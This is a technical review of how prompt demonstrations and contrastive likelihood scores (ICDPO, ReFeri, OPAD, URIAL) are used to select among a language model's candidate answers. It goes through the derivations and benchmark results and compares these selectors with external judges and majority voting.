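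### An equation that can't be right as printed

Both versions of the paper define the probability of an answer as the *sum* of its token probabilities:

π(y | x) = Σᵢ P(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎).

It should be the product. A sum of probabilities can exceed 1, and the derivation doesn't hold for it.

Multiplying token probabilities instead of summing them can change which answer wins. Suppose demonstrations move the token probabilities of one two-token answer from 0.9 and 0.01 to 0.8 and 0.10, and those of another from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6. With products, the first answer becomes 8.9 times as likely and the second 1.4 times, so the first wins with a score of 2.18 to 0.36. With sums, the first goes from 0.91 to 0.90 and scores −0.01, while the second goes from 1.0 to 1.2 and wins with 0.18. The printed formula uses sums, so a token that becomes ten times as likely adds only 0.09 to the first answer's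 total.

The most likely explanation is that the equation is missing a logarithm. Anyone reproducing the results would need to check the code repository that Song and colleagues name to see whether the program adds logarithms, averages them, or follows the equation as written. Averaging would also change the ranking, because it removes most of the effect of length.

### Is a model with demonstrations a stand-in for a trained one?

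To justify the stand-in, Song and colleagues cite Dai and colleagues (2023), who argued that in-context learning works like fine-tuning. The argument concerns attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. The current position produces a query q, and each token in the prompt produces a key and a value. The layer returns a sum of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. If the matches served directly as weights, the sum would split in two:

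output ≈ (W + ΔW)·q,

where W comes from the tokens of the real prompt and ΔW from the tokens of the demonstrations. The demonstrations would then act like a change ΔW to a matrix of weights. Fine-tuning changes weight matrices too, and in a simple linear layer a training step adds a matrix of the same general form, a sum of products of pairs of vectors.

The argument has several gaps. Real attention layers apply a function called softmax, which makes the weights add up to one. Demonstration tokens therefore take weight away from prompt tokens, so the output doesn't split into a demonstration part and a prompt part. The formula also shows only that *some* matrix reproduces the effect of the demonstrations, not that training would produce the same ΔW. Finally, ΔW as written is a sum over tokens, so reordering the demonstrations would leave it unchanged, yet Song and colleagues treat the order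 as crucial.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi disputed the equivalence the same year, after comparing in-context learning with gradient descent (the procedure behind fine-tuning) in LLaMA 7B. The two differed in how much the order of the examples mattered, and they changed the model's output probabilities differently.

Even a perfect equivalence would not complete the derivation, which requires the model that best balances reward against drift. Fine-tuning on good examples teaches a model to imitate them, and a model that imitates two careful answers about medicine is not necessarily optimal for anything people care about.

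The contrastive score can be treated as a reward whether or not in-context learning resembles fine-tuning. If two models give every answer some probability, the formula above with β = 1 shows that the second is exactly optimal for the reward log(second model's probability / first model's probability). The model with demonstrations is therefore always optimal for the contrastive score, even if the demonstrations are bad or irrelevant. Whether the score favors the answers people want depends on how the particular demonstrations change the particular model, which only experiments can show.

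Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) state some of the conditions in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*. Their method, OPAD, uses the same ratio but replaces the demonstrations with a written principle, such as an instruction to answer like a poet. They prove that moving away from the unguided model brings a model closer to the desired behaviour if the unguided model matches that behaviour poorly, the principle matches it well, and the unguided model gives some probability to a wider range of answers than the guided one. The first condition also matters for ICDPO. It is plausible for the base models that Song and colleagues used, but less so for a current chatbot, which developers have already trained on human preferences. For such a chatbot, an answer that the demonstrations make much more likely may just be an unusual one.

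### What else raises the score

The contrastive score S doesn't separate the style of the demonstrations from their quality. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Lin and colleagues that a base model and its aligned version rank the possible next tokens almost identically at most positions. If demonstrations have a similar effect, most tokens add almost nothing to S, and a minority determine the result. Zhu and colleagues also cite the hypothesis that alignment training mainly changes format and style, while knowledge comes from pretraining. If that is right, S would mostly measure whether an answer has the right format and style.

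Developers sometimes want a model to answer in a particular manner. For example, whether a model declines a dangerous request often depends on the first few words of its response. Song and colleagues suggest that harmlessness may need only a change of style, whereas helpfulness needs substance, and their gains in helpfulness started from a much lower base. But scoring manner helps little when all the candidates are polite and one is false.

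In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the source of such shifts. They measured how the log-probability of a fixed answer changes between two contexts, the quantity ICDPO uses, and approximated it as a sum of small contributions from attention layers. Even relatively large contributions can cancel out, so a context strongly affects an answer only if its contributions are big enough and mostly point the same way. These contributions affected key token choices about the structure of the response, the selection of content and factual values. The score therefore responds to substance, at least when the context states a rule or a fact.

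Their two contexts differ only in what the rule or the evidence states. ICDPO's basic score is a cruder comparison because the plain prompt has no demonstrations, so it also differs in length and format. The variant with good and bad demonstrations is closer to a matched pair, especially if each bad answer responds to the same question as a good one.

Longer candidates will probably tend to have higher S unless the program divides by length, whereas plain likelihood tends to be higher for shorter ones. If the model with demonstrations draws each token from its full distribution, the token's average contribution to S is the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions with and without the demonstrations. This can't be negative, so the expected total never falls as an answer gets longer. ICDPO, however, draws only from the most probable tokens, those that together hold 80% of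 the probability, so the average contribution can be slightly negative at some positions.

In the example, candidate C gains 0.3 per token for its sympathetic tone. Six more such tokens would raise its score to 7.2, above B's, and it still wouldn't answer the parent's question. Dividing scores by length would prevent that, because B gains 0.64 per token. The bias toward longer answers may be small when answers are long, since Lin and colleagues also found that aligned and base models differ less as an answer goes on. A few extra tokens would then matter most near the start.

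### ReFeri: a forward score minus a backward score

Lee and colleagues' method, ReFeri, also uses the demonstrations twice, once to generate candidates and once to choose among them by combining two scores. They intend it for any task, including open-ended writing, but their main tests use questions with right and wrong answers.

The *forward score* is the average log-probability of the candidate's tokens with the demonstrations in the prompt. This is plain likelihood, divided by length.

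The *backward score* measures how far the candidate helps the model to reproduce the demonstrations. Call the demonstrations' questions q₁, q₂ and so on, and their answers a₁, a₂ and so on. The program removes demonstration i from the prompt, puts the real question with the candidate answer in its place, and computes

log P(aᵢ | qᵢ, the other demonstrations and the candidate) − log P(aᵢ | qᵢ).

In the full version, the program averages this over all the demonstrations. By default it uses only the demonstration whose question is closest in meaning to the real one, to save time. The selector then returns the candidate with the highest value of

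forward score − backward score.

The reason for subtracting comes from Bayes' rule. Write y for the candidate together with its question, and X for the demonstrations. Then

log P(y) = log P(y | X) − ( log P(X | y) − log P(X) ).

The first term on the right is the forward score, and the bracket is the backward score. The left-hand side is the likelihood of the answer without demonstrations. In exact arithmetic, the demonstrations therefore cancel out, and ReFeri reduces to this likelihood.

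The same rule connects ReFeri to ICDPO, which Lee and colleagues don't cite. Rearranging the identity gives

log P(X | y) − log P(X) = log P(y | X) − log P(y).

The right-hand side is ICDPO's contrastive score, apart from a term for the question that is the same for every candidate. If an answer has a probability of 0.01 without the demonstrations and 0.04 with them, ICDPO gives it a score of log 4, or 1.39. By Bayes' rule, the demonstrations are also four times as likely given the answer, so the backward score is 1.39 as well. ICDPO picks the candidate with the highest score, while ReFeri subtracts this score.

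Subtracting candidate B's exact backward score of 7.0 from its total forward log-probability of −10.0 gives −17.0, its log-probability without demonstrations. The same calculation gives −3.0 for A. An exact version of ReFeri would select the answer that tells the parent to go ahead.

### Why ReFeri doesn't collapse in practice

A language model's probabilities don't obey Bayes' rule exactly. The forward score comes from a text in which the demonstrations come before the answer, and the backward score comes from one in which the answer comes before a demonstration. The model predicts each text from left to right, and its predictions for the two texts need not agree. Lee and colleagues accept that the formula is an identity, but use it only as a guide for designing a score.

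ReFeri also deliberately departs from the identity. It averages over tokens, keeps the other demonstrations in the prompt, and usually scores only one demonstration. The scoring model may also differ from the generator. When GPT-4o generated the candidates, Lee and colleagues computed the probabilities with LLaMA-3.1-8B. In that case, ReFeri is a form of external selection that needs no training.

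With these changes, the backward score ranks candidates only by how well the model predicts one demonstration's answer when the candidate sits among several other good examples. The score's second term, log P(aᵢ | qᵢ), doesn't involve the candidate, so it has no effect on the ranking. With the other examples there, the candidate can make little difference. For LLaMA-3.1-8B's answers to team-allocation puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for the average forward score ran from −1.64 to −1.46, and the one for the average backward score from 0.640 to 0.642. If both averages cover the same answers, the backward score varied roughly a hundredth as much as the forward score.

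In ordinary use, ReFeri is close to choosing by the forward score alone, and leaving out the backward score changed average accuracy by at most 0.2 points. ReFeri as built relies on the demonstrations, mostly through the forward score, although the exact identity would make it ignore them.

### Should an answer gain or lose by resembling the examples?

ICDPO and ReFeri give the same quantity opposite signs, and the explanation for ReFeri's sign has changed. The first version of ReFeri, by Lee and colleagues in June 2025, called the backward term a "consistency" score and described it as a check on whether the answer fits the demonstrations. But it subtracted the term, so greater consistency lowered an answer's score. That version also included the plain likelihood with an adjustable weight, which would have had no effect if the identity were exact.

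The latest version drops the mixing and calls the term a reconstruction *penalty*, on the grounds that an answer that makes the demonstrations easy to reproduce may be copying their surface features instead of answering the question. The forward score already rewards following the examples, and the penalty is meant to keep it from rewarding mimicry.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 1,687 sets of five candidates. In each set, they pasted text from a demonstration's answer in front of the wrong candidate with the lowest forward score. When they pasted in the whole demonstration answer, choosing by the forward score alone was right 33.3% of the time, down from 45.3%, while ReFeri was right 47.5% of the time. The pasted text raised the backward score more than the forward score, so subtracting the backward score removed the wrong candidate's advantage.

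By the same logic, a selector that *maximises* the backward score would tend to choose the pasted answer. ICDPO could in principle make this error, but Song and colleagues' candidates had no pasted text, and a generator seldom copies an entire demonstration unprompted.

The effect was smaller with real candidates. For questions with both right and wrong candidates, Lee and colleagues compared the right candidate with the highest forward score to the wrong candidate with the highest forward score. When the wrong candidate was much more similar to the retrieved demonstration, the penalty raised accuracy on these pairs from 44.9% to 47.1%. When the right candidate was much more similar, the penalty lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 74.1%. The right answer was therefore sometimes the one closer to the demonstration, and the penalty did little harm in those cases, but its benefit in the other cases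 was also small.

They also found that the backward score's correlation with correctness was no stronger than 0.09 on any of the seven tasks. A simpler variant uses the candidate as the only example in the prompt, which makes it closer to the exact Bayes term and so to ICDPO's score. This variant's correlation with word overlap between candidate and demonstration was 0.76 on the team-allocation puzzles and 0.64 on puzzles about where objects are, but only 0.05 on MATH500 and 0.04 on GPQA. These correlations are for whole sets of candidates, but selection depends on differences between answers to the same question, which may be smaller.

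This is a warning about using ICDPO for reasoning tasks, where an answer can resemble a worked example and still be wrong. It is a weaker objection to the use Song and colleagues had in mind. If the demonstrations politely decline harmful requests, a candidate that resembles them probably does too, so resemblance is close to what the developer wants to measure. ReFeri's tests contain no questions about harm, so they can't show whether the plus sign is right for that use.

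Both methods can be written as ranking candidates by D + w·S, where D is a candidate's total log-probability without demonstrations, S is its contrastive score, and w sets how much the effect of the demonstrations counts.

| Weight w | What the ranking uses | Winner in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Likelihood without demonstrations (ReFeri's exact identity) | A |
| 1 | Likelihood with demonstrations (the forward score, before dividing by length) | A |
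| 2 | Likelihood with demonstrations, plus their push a second time | B |
| Very large | The push alone (ICDPO) | B |

The winner changes from A to B at w = 1.75. OPAD applies the same kind of weighting while the model is generating text. It multiplies each token's probability under the principle by the ratio of its probabilities with and without the principle, raised to the power 1/β. Ignoring a term for the preceding token, this corresponds to w = 1 + 1/β. If the principle raises one token from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the only alternative from 0.8 to 0.6, then with β = 1 OPAD gives the first token a probability of 0.64 after normalization.

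If ICDPO searched through every possible answer, its very large weight could make it choose a bizarre text that is improbable with the demonstrations but nearly impossible without them. Sampling protects against this because the candidates come from the model with demonstrations, so each is at least a plausible answer to the prompt. This protection is strong with three candidates but weakens as N grows, for the same reason that a reward model's rare mistakes become more likely to win.

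## How well has scoring with prompt examples worked in experiments?

ICDPO's demonstrations improve the candidates before the contrastive score chooses among them, so its results combine two effects. Song and colleagues ran comparisons that separate these effects, and nearly all of the improvement came from better candidates.

The experiments used three 2023 base models with about 7 billion parameters each: LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Each model wrote three candidate answers with two demonstrations in its prompt. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations for training models to be helpful and harmless. A reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, graded the answer each method returned but took no part in choosing it. Its scores have no natural unit. For scale, the answers stored in HH-RLHF average −11.7, and those of Llama-2-7B-chat, which wrote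 the demonstrations, average 83.6.

| Answer returned | LLaMA | LLaMA-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer, no demonstrations | −36.5 | −30.7 | −11.8 |
| Best-of-N without demonstrations, scored by Llama-2-7B-chat | −31.0 | −22.8 | 0.5 |
| Random one of three, with demonstrations | 18.1 | 57.0 | 63.7 |
| Best of three by contrastive score | 25.6 | 62.3 | 68.8 |
| Best of three, good demonstrations against bad | 28.5 | 63.7 | 71.2 |
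| The same, with retrieved demonstrations | 51.6 | 69.7 | 73.6 |

Without selection, demonstrations raised the average score by 55 points for LLaMA, 88 for LLaMA-2 and 76 for Mistral. Choosing among the three candidates by contrastive score added 7.5, 5.3 and 5.1 points, respectively. Selection therefore accounted for about 12% of the total gain for LLaMA and 6% for the other two models.

Those small gains are probably real. Song and colleagues measured performance without selection in two ways, by picking one of the three candidates at random and by generating only one. The two results should differ only by chance, and they differed by 0.8, 1.8 and 0.1 points. The evidence that contrasting good demonstrations with bad ones helps is weaker, since that variant beat the basic score by only 1.4 to 2.9 points.

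### The external baseline had worse candidates

ICDPO beat best-of-N with an external scorer by 57 points on LLaMA, 85 on LLaMA-2 and 68 on Mistral. But most of the gap existed before either method chose an answer, because the external scorer chose among answers that the base models wrote without demonstrations.

The scorer was Llama-2-7B-chat rather than a reward model in the usual sense, and it scored each candidate by the probabilities it gave to the candidate's text. On all three generators, its picks were less harmless than a single answer, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, and all of the improvement came from the helpfulness prompts. A reward model trained on comparisons might have done better.

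Selecting with the external scorer still gained 5.5, 7.9 and 12.3 points over a single answer from the same prompt, more than ICDPO's selection gained on two of the three models. Answers written without demonstrations probably vary more in quality, so selection can help more, and these figures therefore don't show which scorer is better.

The gain from selection also depends on the prompts. In the first version of the paper, from 2024, Song and colleagues reported results on SyntheticGPT, a dataset of ordinary instructions. Mistral scored 34.8 with one answer and no demonstrations, 88.0 with external selection and 113.7 with ICDPO. External selection achieved about two thirds of ICDPO's gain for Mistral, but only about 15% for LLaMA and LLaMA-2, which started more than 130 points lower. This is probably because Mistral already wrote some good answers to these instructions, which a selector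 could then pick.

On HH-RLHF, ICDPO's selection helped more on the helpful prompts, where it added 8.5, 10.8 and 5.7 points, than on the harmless ones, where the changes were 6.5, −0.2 and 4.5. The harmless prompts left little room for improvement, since a random answer from LLaMA-2 with demonstrations already scored 97 and Llama-2-7B-chat itself scores 106. The smaller gains there are therefore only weak evidence against the idea that the contrastive score mainly rewards a careful manner.

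### Ranking the same three answers

To test the scores alone, Song and colleagues sampled three candidates for each of 200 prompts, with demonstrations in the prompt, and had GPT-4 rank them. They then evaluated each scorer by mean reciprocal rank. A scorer earns 1 for a prompt if it ranks GPT-4's favourite first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third. Random ordering averages (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or about 0.61, so better-than-chance scores fall in the narrow range between 0.61 and 1. With 200 prompts, chance alone moves a random scorer's average by about 0.02.

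The OpenAssistant reward model led in most cases, and Llama-2-7B-chat came second. The contrastive scores were somewhat lower, though the version with good and bad demonstrations sometimes came close to Llama-2-7B-chat. Plain likelihood with the demonstrations in the prompt did much worse than all of these, so the subtraction in ICDPO's score matters for chat.

The result supports using the OpenAssistant model as the grader, since it agreed best with an independent judge. It also means the best selector in the study was usually external. Song and colleagues didn't report what happens when the OpenAssistant model chooses among candidates written with demonstrations, and grading the outcome with the same model would have been circular.

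GPT-4 is not a human judge, and a scorer that shares its tastes would look better than it is.

### Whose answers make good demonstrations?

Good demonstrations matter more to ICDPO than the score does. The table gives results for the basic method with example answers from three sources.

| Source of the demonstrations | Score of the source's own answers | LLaMA | LLaMA-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
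| None (a single answer) | – | −36.5 | −30.7 | −11.8 |
| Original HH-RLHF answers | −11.7 | −20.0 | −16.1 | −12.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 89.9 | 20.3 | 53.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 83.6 | 25.6 | 62.3 | 68.8 |

With the original HH-RLHF answers as demonstrations, Mistral did no better than with no demonstrations, even though it could choose among three candidates. Its own answers were already about as good as those answers.

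GPT-3.5-turbo wrote better answers than Llama-2-7B-chat, but its answers worked less well as demonstrations for all three models. Song and colleagues suggest that Llama-2-7B-chat's text is easier to imitate because it is closer to what open base models would write. They found that all three base models predicted Llama-2-7B-chat's answers better than GPT-3.5-turbo's, which fits this explanation, though a comparison of two sources can't establish it.

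Retrieving similar demonstrations raised LLaMA's score with the basic method from 25.6 to 50.2, but added only 6.0 points for LLaMA-2 and 2.1 for Mistral. Song and colleagues did not test retrieving demonstrations and then picking a response at random, so it isn't clear whether retrieval improved the candidates, the choice among them, or both. In the first version of the paper, adding retrieval to the good-against-bad score lowered the results of all three models when the demonstrations were original HH-RLHF answers. Song and colleagues attribute this to the answers people chose not being good enough, and the rejected ones not being bad enough, for the contrast to mean much.

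Results improved as the number of demonstrations rose from one to five, but only slightly from four to five.

### Against fine-tuning

A developer with a store of good answers could train on them instead. Song and colleagues tried this with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model without changing its original weights. They tested two methods: training the model to imitate the good answers, and DPO, which also uses the rejected ones.

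| Method | Source of examples | LLaMA | LLaMA-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation training | Llama-2-7B-chat | 34.7 | 57.6 | 63.4 |
| DPO | Llama-2-7B-chat | 43.0 | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| ICDPO, basic | Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.6 | 62.3 | 68.8 |
| ICDPO, good against bad, with retrieval | Llama-2-7B-chat | 51.6 | 69.7 | 73.6 |
| DPO | GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.9 | 95.0 | 86.6 |
| ICDPO, good against bad, with retrieval | GPT-3.5-turbo | 42.9 | 63.4 | 65.9 |

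Basic ICDPO did worse than DPO on all three models, but the full version beat DPO on all three when it used Llama-2-7B-chat's examples. The full version avoids training but still needs a large store of examples to search.

With examples from GPT-3.5-turbo, DPO beat ICDPO by 32 points on LLaMA-2 and 21 on Mistral. These results appear in the 2024 version, but the 2025 conference version keeps only the fine-tuning comparison on Llama-2-7B-chat's examples, where ICDPO does best. Two demonstrations plus response selection can match light fine-tuning when the examples suit the model, but can fall far short when fine-tuning makes better use of them.

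Fine-tuned models can use the contrastive score too. In the 2024 version, Song and colleagues chose among a DPO model's answers by comparing its probabilities with those of the model before training. ICDPO's derivation describes this case, which uses a trained model rather than a stand-in. The contrastive score improved results for all six combinations of model and data, by 0.6 to 9.3 points. For these runs they took the n-th root of each answer's probability, which amounts to averaging the log-probabilities over its n tokens and removes most of the advantage of long answers.

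### GPT-4 as the grader

Song and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares answers to 805 general instructions with reference answers. The win rates are corrected for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. The demonstrations for ICDPO came from the benchmark's human-annotated answers. Besides external selection, the comparison included RAIN, the search method in which a model evaluates its own partial answers, and URIAL, which puts three fixed, hand-written examples and a list of rules before every prompt.

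Using LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, ICDPO won 10.0%, 18.7% and 26.5% of comparisons, respectively. RAIN won 6.8%, 16.3% and 26.3%, URIAL won 5.4%, 7.0% and 21.9%, and external selection without demonstrations won 1.6%, 6.3% and 17.1%. With Mistral, ICDPO's lead over RAIN amounts to fewer than two prompts. URIAL returns one answer but also uses different examples, so ICDPO's lead over it can't be attributed to selection alone.

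In the same comparison on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts, all these methods fell far short of a model with full alignment training. Song and colleagues thought the usual reference, GPT-4, was too strong, so they used answers from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small tuned model. ICDPO with Mistral had a win rate of 7.8%, compared with 6.0% for URIAL, the best baseline. The paper reports this lead as 2.8 points, but the win rates differ by 1.8. With the other two generators, ICDPO led the best baseline by 0.1 points, or half a prompt.

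### ReFeri on questions with right answers

Lee and colleagues tested ReFeri on seven benchmarks, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. Each generator wrote five candidates per question with worked examples in the prompt. Averaged over all tasks and three generators, ReFeri's picks were right 4.8 percentage points more often than random picks.

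That average mixes self-selection, where LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scored its own answers, with external selection, where it scored those of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The prompt-based column shows results for a model that reads all the candidates together and picks the most consistent one.

| Generator | Random pick, no examples | Random pick, with examples | Prompt-based pick | ReFeri |
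|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (self-selection) | 39.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.0 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 63.0 | 68.4 | 70.2 | 71.4 |

Self-selection had the largest gain, at 8.7 points. This may be because the scorer matched the generator, or because LLaMA got the most questions wrong and so had the most room to improve. The largest single increase was on puzzles about allocating people to teams, from 64.8% to 80.0%.

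In ReFeri's experiments, selecting among responses accounted for about 70% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's improvement over a random response generated without examples, and for 36% to 46% of the OpenAI models' improvement. For ICDPO, the share was at most 12%. Much of the difference comes from the generators. ReFeri used models already trained to follow instructions, whereas ICDPO used base models that barely behaved like assistants until they saw demonstrations.

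An older score, CoT-WP, achieved much of the 8.7 points without ReFeri's formula, reaching 49.8% on LLaMA's candidates. CoT-WP measures the probability gap between the two most likely tokens at the position of the final answer, also with the worked examples in the prompt. The comparison lacks a plain majority vote, the obvious baseline when answers are short. On competition mathematics, the prompt-based pick slightly beat ReFeri for both OpenAI generators.

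### What each term of ReFeri adds

Lee and colleagues tested parts of the score separately and together on GPT-4o-mini's candidates for two benchmarks. On MATH500, a random pick was right 75.2% of the time. The forward score, the likelihood of the answer with the examples in the prompt, raised this to 77.6%. The backward score, which measures how much the answer helps predict the examples, did no better than random on its own, at 75.2%. Combining the two gave 77.8%, and adding the likelihood of the answer without the examples gave 78.2%.

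MATH500 has 500 problems, so the backward score contributed one problem and the plain likelihood two. On GPQA, which has 198 questions, the whole method gained 1.1 points, or about two questions. The forward score accounted for most of the gain this experiment can detect, whereas likelihood with demonstrations ranked answers badly in the chat experiments. The tasks differ, and so do the demonstrations, which show how to reason here and how to behave in the chat experiments.

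The gain also seems fairly robust in other tests. Across three different sets of examples, ReFeri beat a random pick by an average of 2.8 points. When the number of candidates rose from 1 to 15, GPT-4o-mini's score increased from 75.6% to 86.0% on the team puzzles and from 41.4% to 45.5% on GPQA. A scorer with only 1 billion parameters did well on MATH500, but using the largest scorer, with 70 billion, helped on GPQA.

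Experiments with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained for long reasoning, most clearly separate the effect of examples on writing answers from their effect on choosing among them. The model wrote and scored its own answers. When it wrote candidates with worked examples in the prompt, their average accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 fell from 52.7% to 44.0%. When it wrote candidates without examples and ReFeri used the examples only to choose among them, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 63.3%. That gain is about three problems, so the result needs repeating on a larger set. The same procedure raised accuracy from 84.5% to 90.0% on AMC 2023, an easier competition.

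There is little evidence that scoring with prompt examples works for open-ended writing. When GPT-4o-mini wrote news headlines and paper titles in a particular user's style, the candidates ReFeri picked shared more words with the headlines and titles the user had actually written than the average candidate did. LLaMA-3.1-8B did the scoring, so this was external selection. Word overlap is a crude measure of quality.

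### Can demonstrations replace alignment training?

ICDPO's largest gains came from giving demonstrations to base models, which matters in practice only if a base model with demonstrations can rival a tuned one. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that it can. They compared Llama-2 with its chat version and found that the chat model's chosen token was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. The larger shifts mostly involved words of style and caution, such as "However" and "sorry", so they built URIAL, which uses three examples to prompt a base model to produce such words. On their own set of 1,000 instructions, base models with URIAL matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat.

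That result did not generalise well. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran URIAL on MT-Bench, a standard test in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to a question and a follow-up on a scale of 1 to 10. Each cell below gives the score for the question, then the follow-up.

| Model | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
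|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 6.61 | 7.37 / 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 / 4.65 | 8.29 / 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 5.09 | 8.96 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 5.04 | 8.96 / 9.03 |

On the first question, URIAL outscored the tuned versions of Llama-2-70B and an early Mistral model, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested, but scored below the tuned versions of the other seven models. The gap was wide for stronger models and widest on follow-up questions, perhaps because URIAL's examples contain none. Two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

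Zhao and colleagues also found that part of URIAL's success came from the settings for picking tokens. With a penalty on repeated tokens and the most probable token always chosen, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. If the same holds for ICDPO's base models, better settings would have raised their scores without demonstrations. The total gain would then be smaller, and choosing among responses would account for a larger share of it.

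The answers in the examples have to match their questions. When Zhao and colleagues kept URIAL's three answers but moved each one to the next question, Mistral's score fell from 6.99 to 5.04, below the 6.52 it got with no examples. Showing the answers without the questions barely lowered the score (6.94). A mismatched example seems to be worse than none, which is a reason to check stored demonstrations before retrieving them.

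Adding more good examples helped until there were 10 to 30, then stopped helping. Searching for three extra examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-question score on MT-Bench from 6.95 to 7.81, while the tuned version scored 8.27. The search optimised the MT-Bench score, so some of that gain may not carry over to other prompts. When Zhao and colleagues gave fine-tuning and prompting the same small set of high-quality examples, the two did about equally well on first questions, but fine-tuning did clearly better on follow-ups.

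*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* reports that prompting beat fine-tuning on tasks that need knowledge or tool use, but was weaker at following instructions and holding longer conversations.

### Demonstrations for writing, a reward model for choosing

If demonstrations help most by improving the candidates, a developer can use them to generate answers and use a reward model to choose among them. *Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) takes this approach. It retrieves high-reward examples that resemble the current prompt, and the generator rewrites them in the format and style of the task. The generator then samples N answers with the rewritten examples in its prompt as demonstrations, and a reward model picks one.

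Song and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo's good answers were hard for base models to imitate. The rewriting step may help with this, because an answer that the generator has rewritten is text it would plausibly produce.

Lei and colleagues tested safety and mathematical reasoning with several generators. They report better results at a fixed N, and that a smaller N was enough to reach a given result. The coverage formula shows why this could save many samples. If 5% of a generator's answers are acceptable, it takes 45 candidates for a 90% chance of getting at least one. If demonstrations raise the share to 20%, it takes 11. This assumes that the reward model recognises the acceptable answer. A smaller N also gives the reward model fewer chances to pick an answer it overrates.

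## Does a model choose as well as an outside judge when both see the same answers?

In a small chat test, Song and colleagues had an outside reward model and the generator's own contrastive scores rank the same three answers, and the reward model's ranking was closer to GPT-4's. The larger tests use questions with right answers. In these tests, a generator that grades its own candidates rarely beats a majority vote over them, while outside judges beat the vote on some tasks and do worse on others.

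### Twelve candidates from one generator

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) drew 12 candidates per question from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and had several selectors choose among them. For self-scoring, Qwen3-235B read each candidate separately and rated its correctness from 0 to 10. The jury method had three other models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) each solve the question once without seeing the candidates, then chose the candidate whose final answer matched the largest number of theirs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

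| Benchmark (questions) | Majority vote | Self-scoring | Jury of other models | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| MATH-500 (500) | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GPQA (198) | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (1,000) | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 |

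Self-scoring did worse than the vote on five benchmarks, tied it on AIME 2025, and beat it by one question on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, self-scoring got 14 fewer questions right. When Liu repeated the test with DeepSeek-V3.2 as both generator and judge, self-scoring did worse than the vote on five benchmarks and tied it on two.

The vote has an advantage in this setup because it uses all 12 candidates at once, while the judge sees one at a time. Liu acknowledges that a more elaborate prompt or a tournament of pairwise comparisons might narrow the gap.

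Four outside verifiers, all trained for mathematics, scored the same candidates on four of the benchmarks. The two Qwen verifiers score each step, AceMath scores the whole solution, and ThinkPRM writes out its checks before giving a verdict.

| Selector | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-scoring | 93.2 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 26.3 |
| Majority vote | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
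| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 26.8 |

The outside verifiers beat self-scoring in 13 of the 16 comparisons, tied in two and lost one. They won only five against the vote, which needs no judge. All four verifiers trailed the vote on GPQA, whose science questions lie outside their training. Many of the margins are small, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points.

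### Why other models' answers help

Two samples from one model tend to fail on the same questions. Liu measured this by marking each answer 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, then correlating two solvers' marks. Averaged over five benchmarks, the correlation was 0.68 for two samples from the same model, 0.52 for different models in the Qwen family, and 0.47 for models from different families.

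Suppose each of two solvers gets 40% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, the second would miss 40% of the questions that the first missed. If their errors had a correlation of 0.47, it would miss 68% of them, and at 0.68 it would miss 81%. Even models from different families often miss the same questions, partly because some questions are hard for all of them.

A vote can still pick the right answer when some solvers are wrong, if their wrong answers differ. If two of four solvers find the right answer and the other two give different wrong answers, the right answer wins with two votes to one each. If the other two give the same wrong answer, the vote is tied. Samples from a single model are more likely to repeat one wrong answer, which is why drawing more of them stops helping. On AIME 2024, voting over 32 samples from Qwen3-235B reached only 43.3%.

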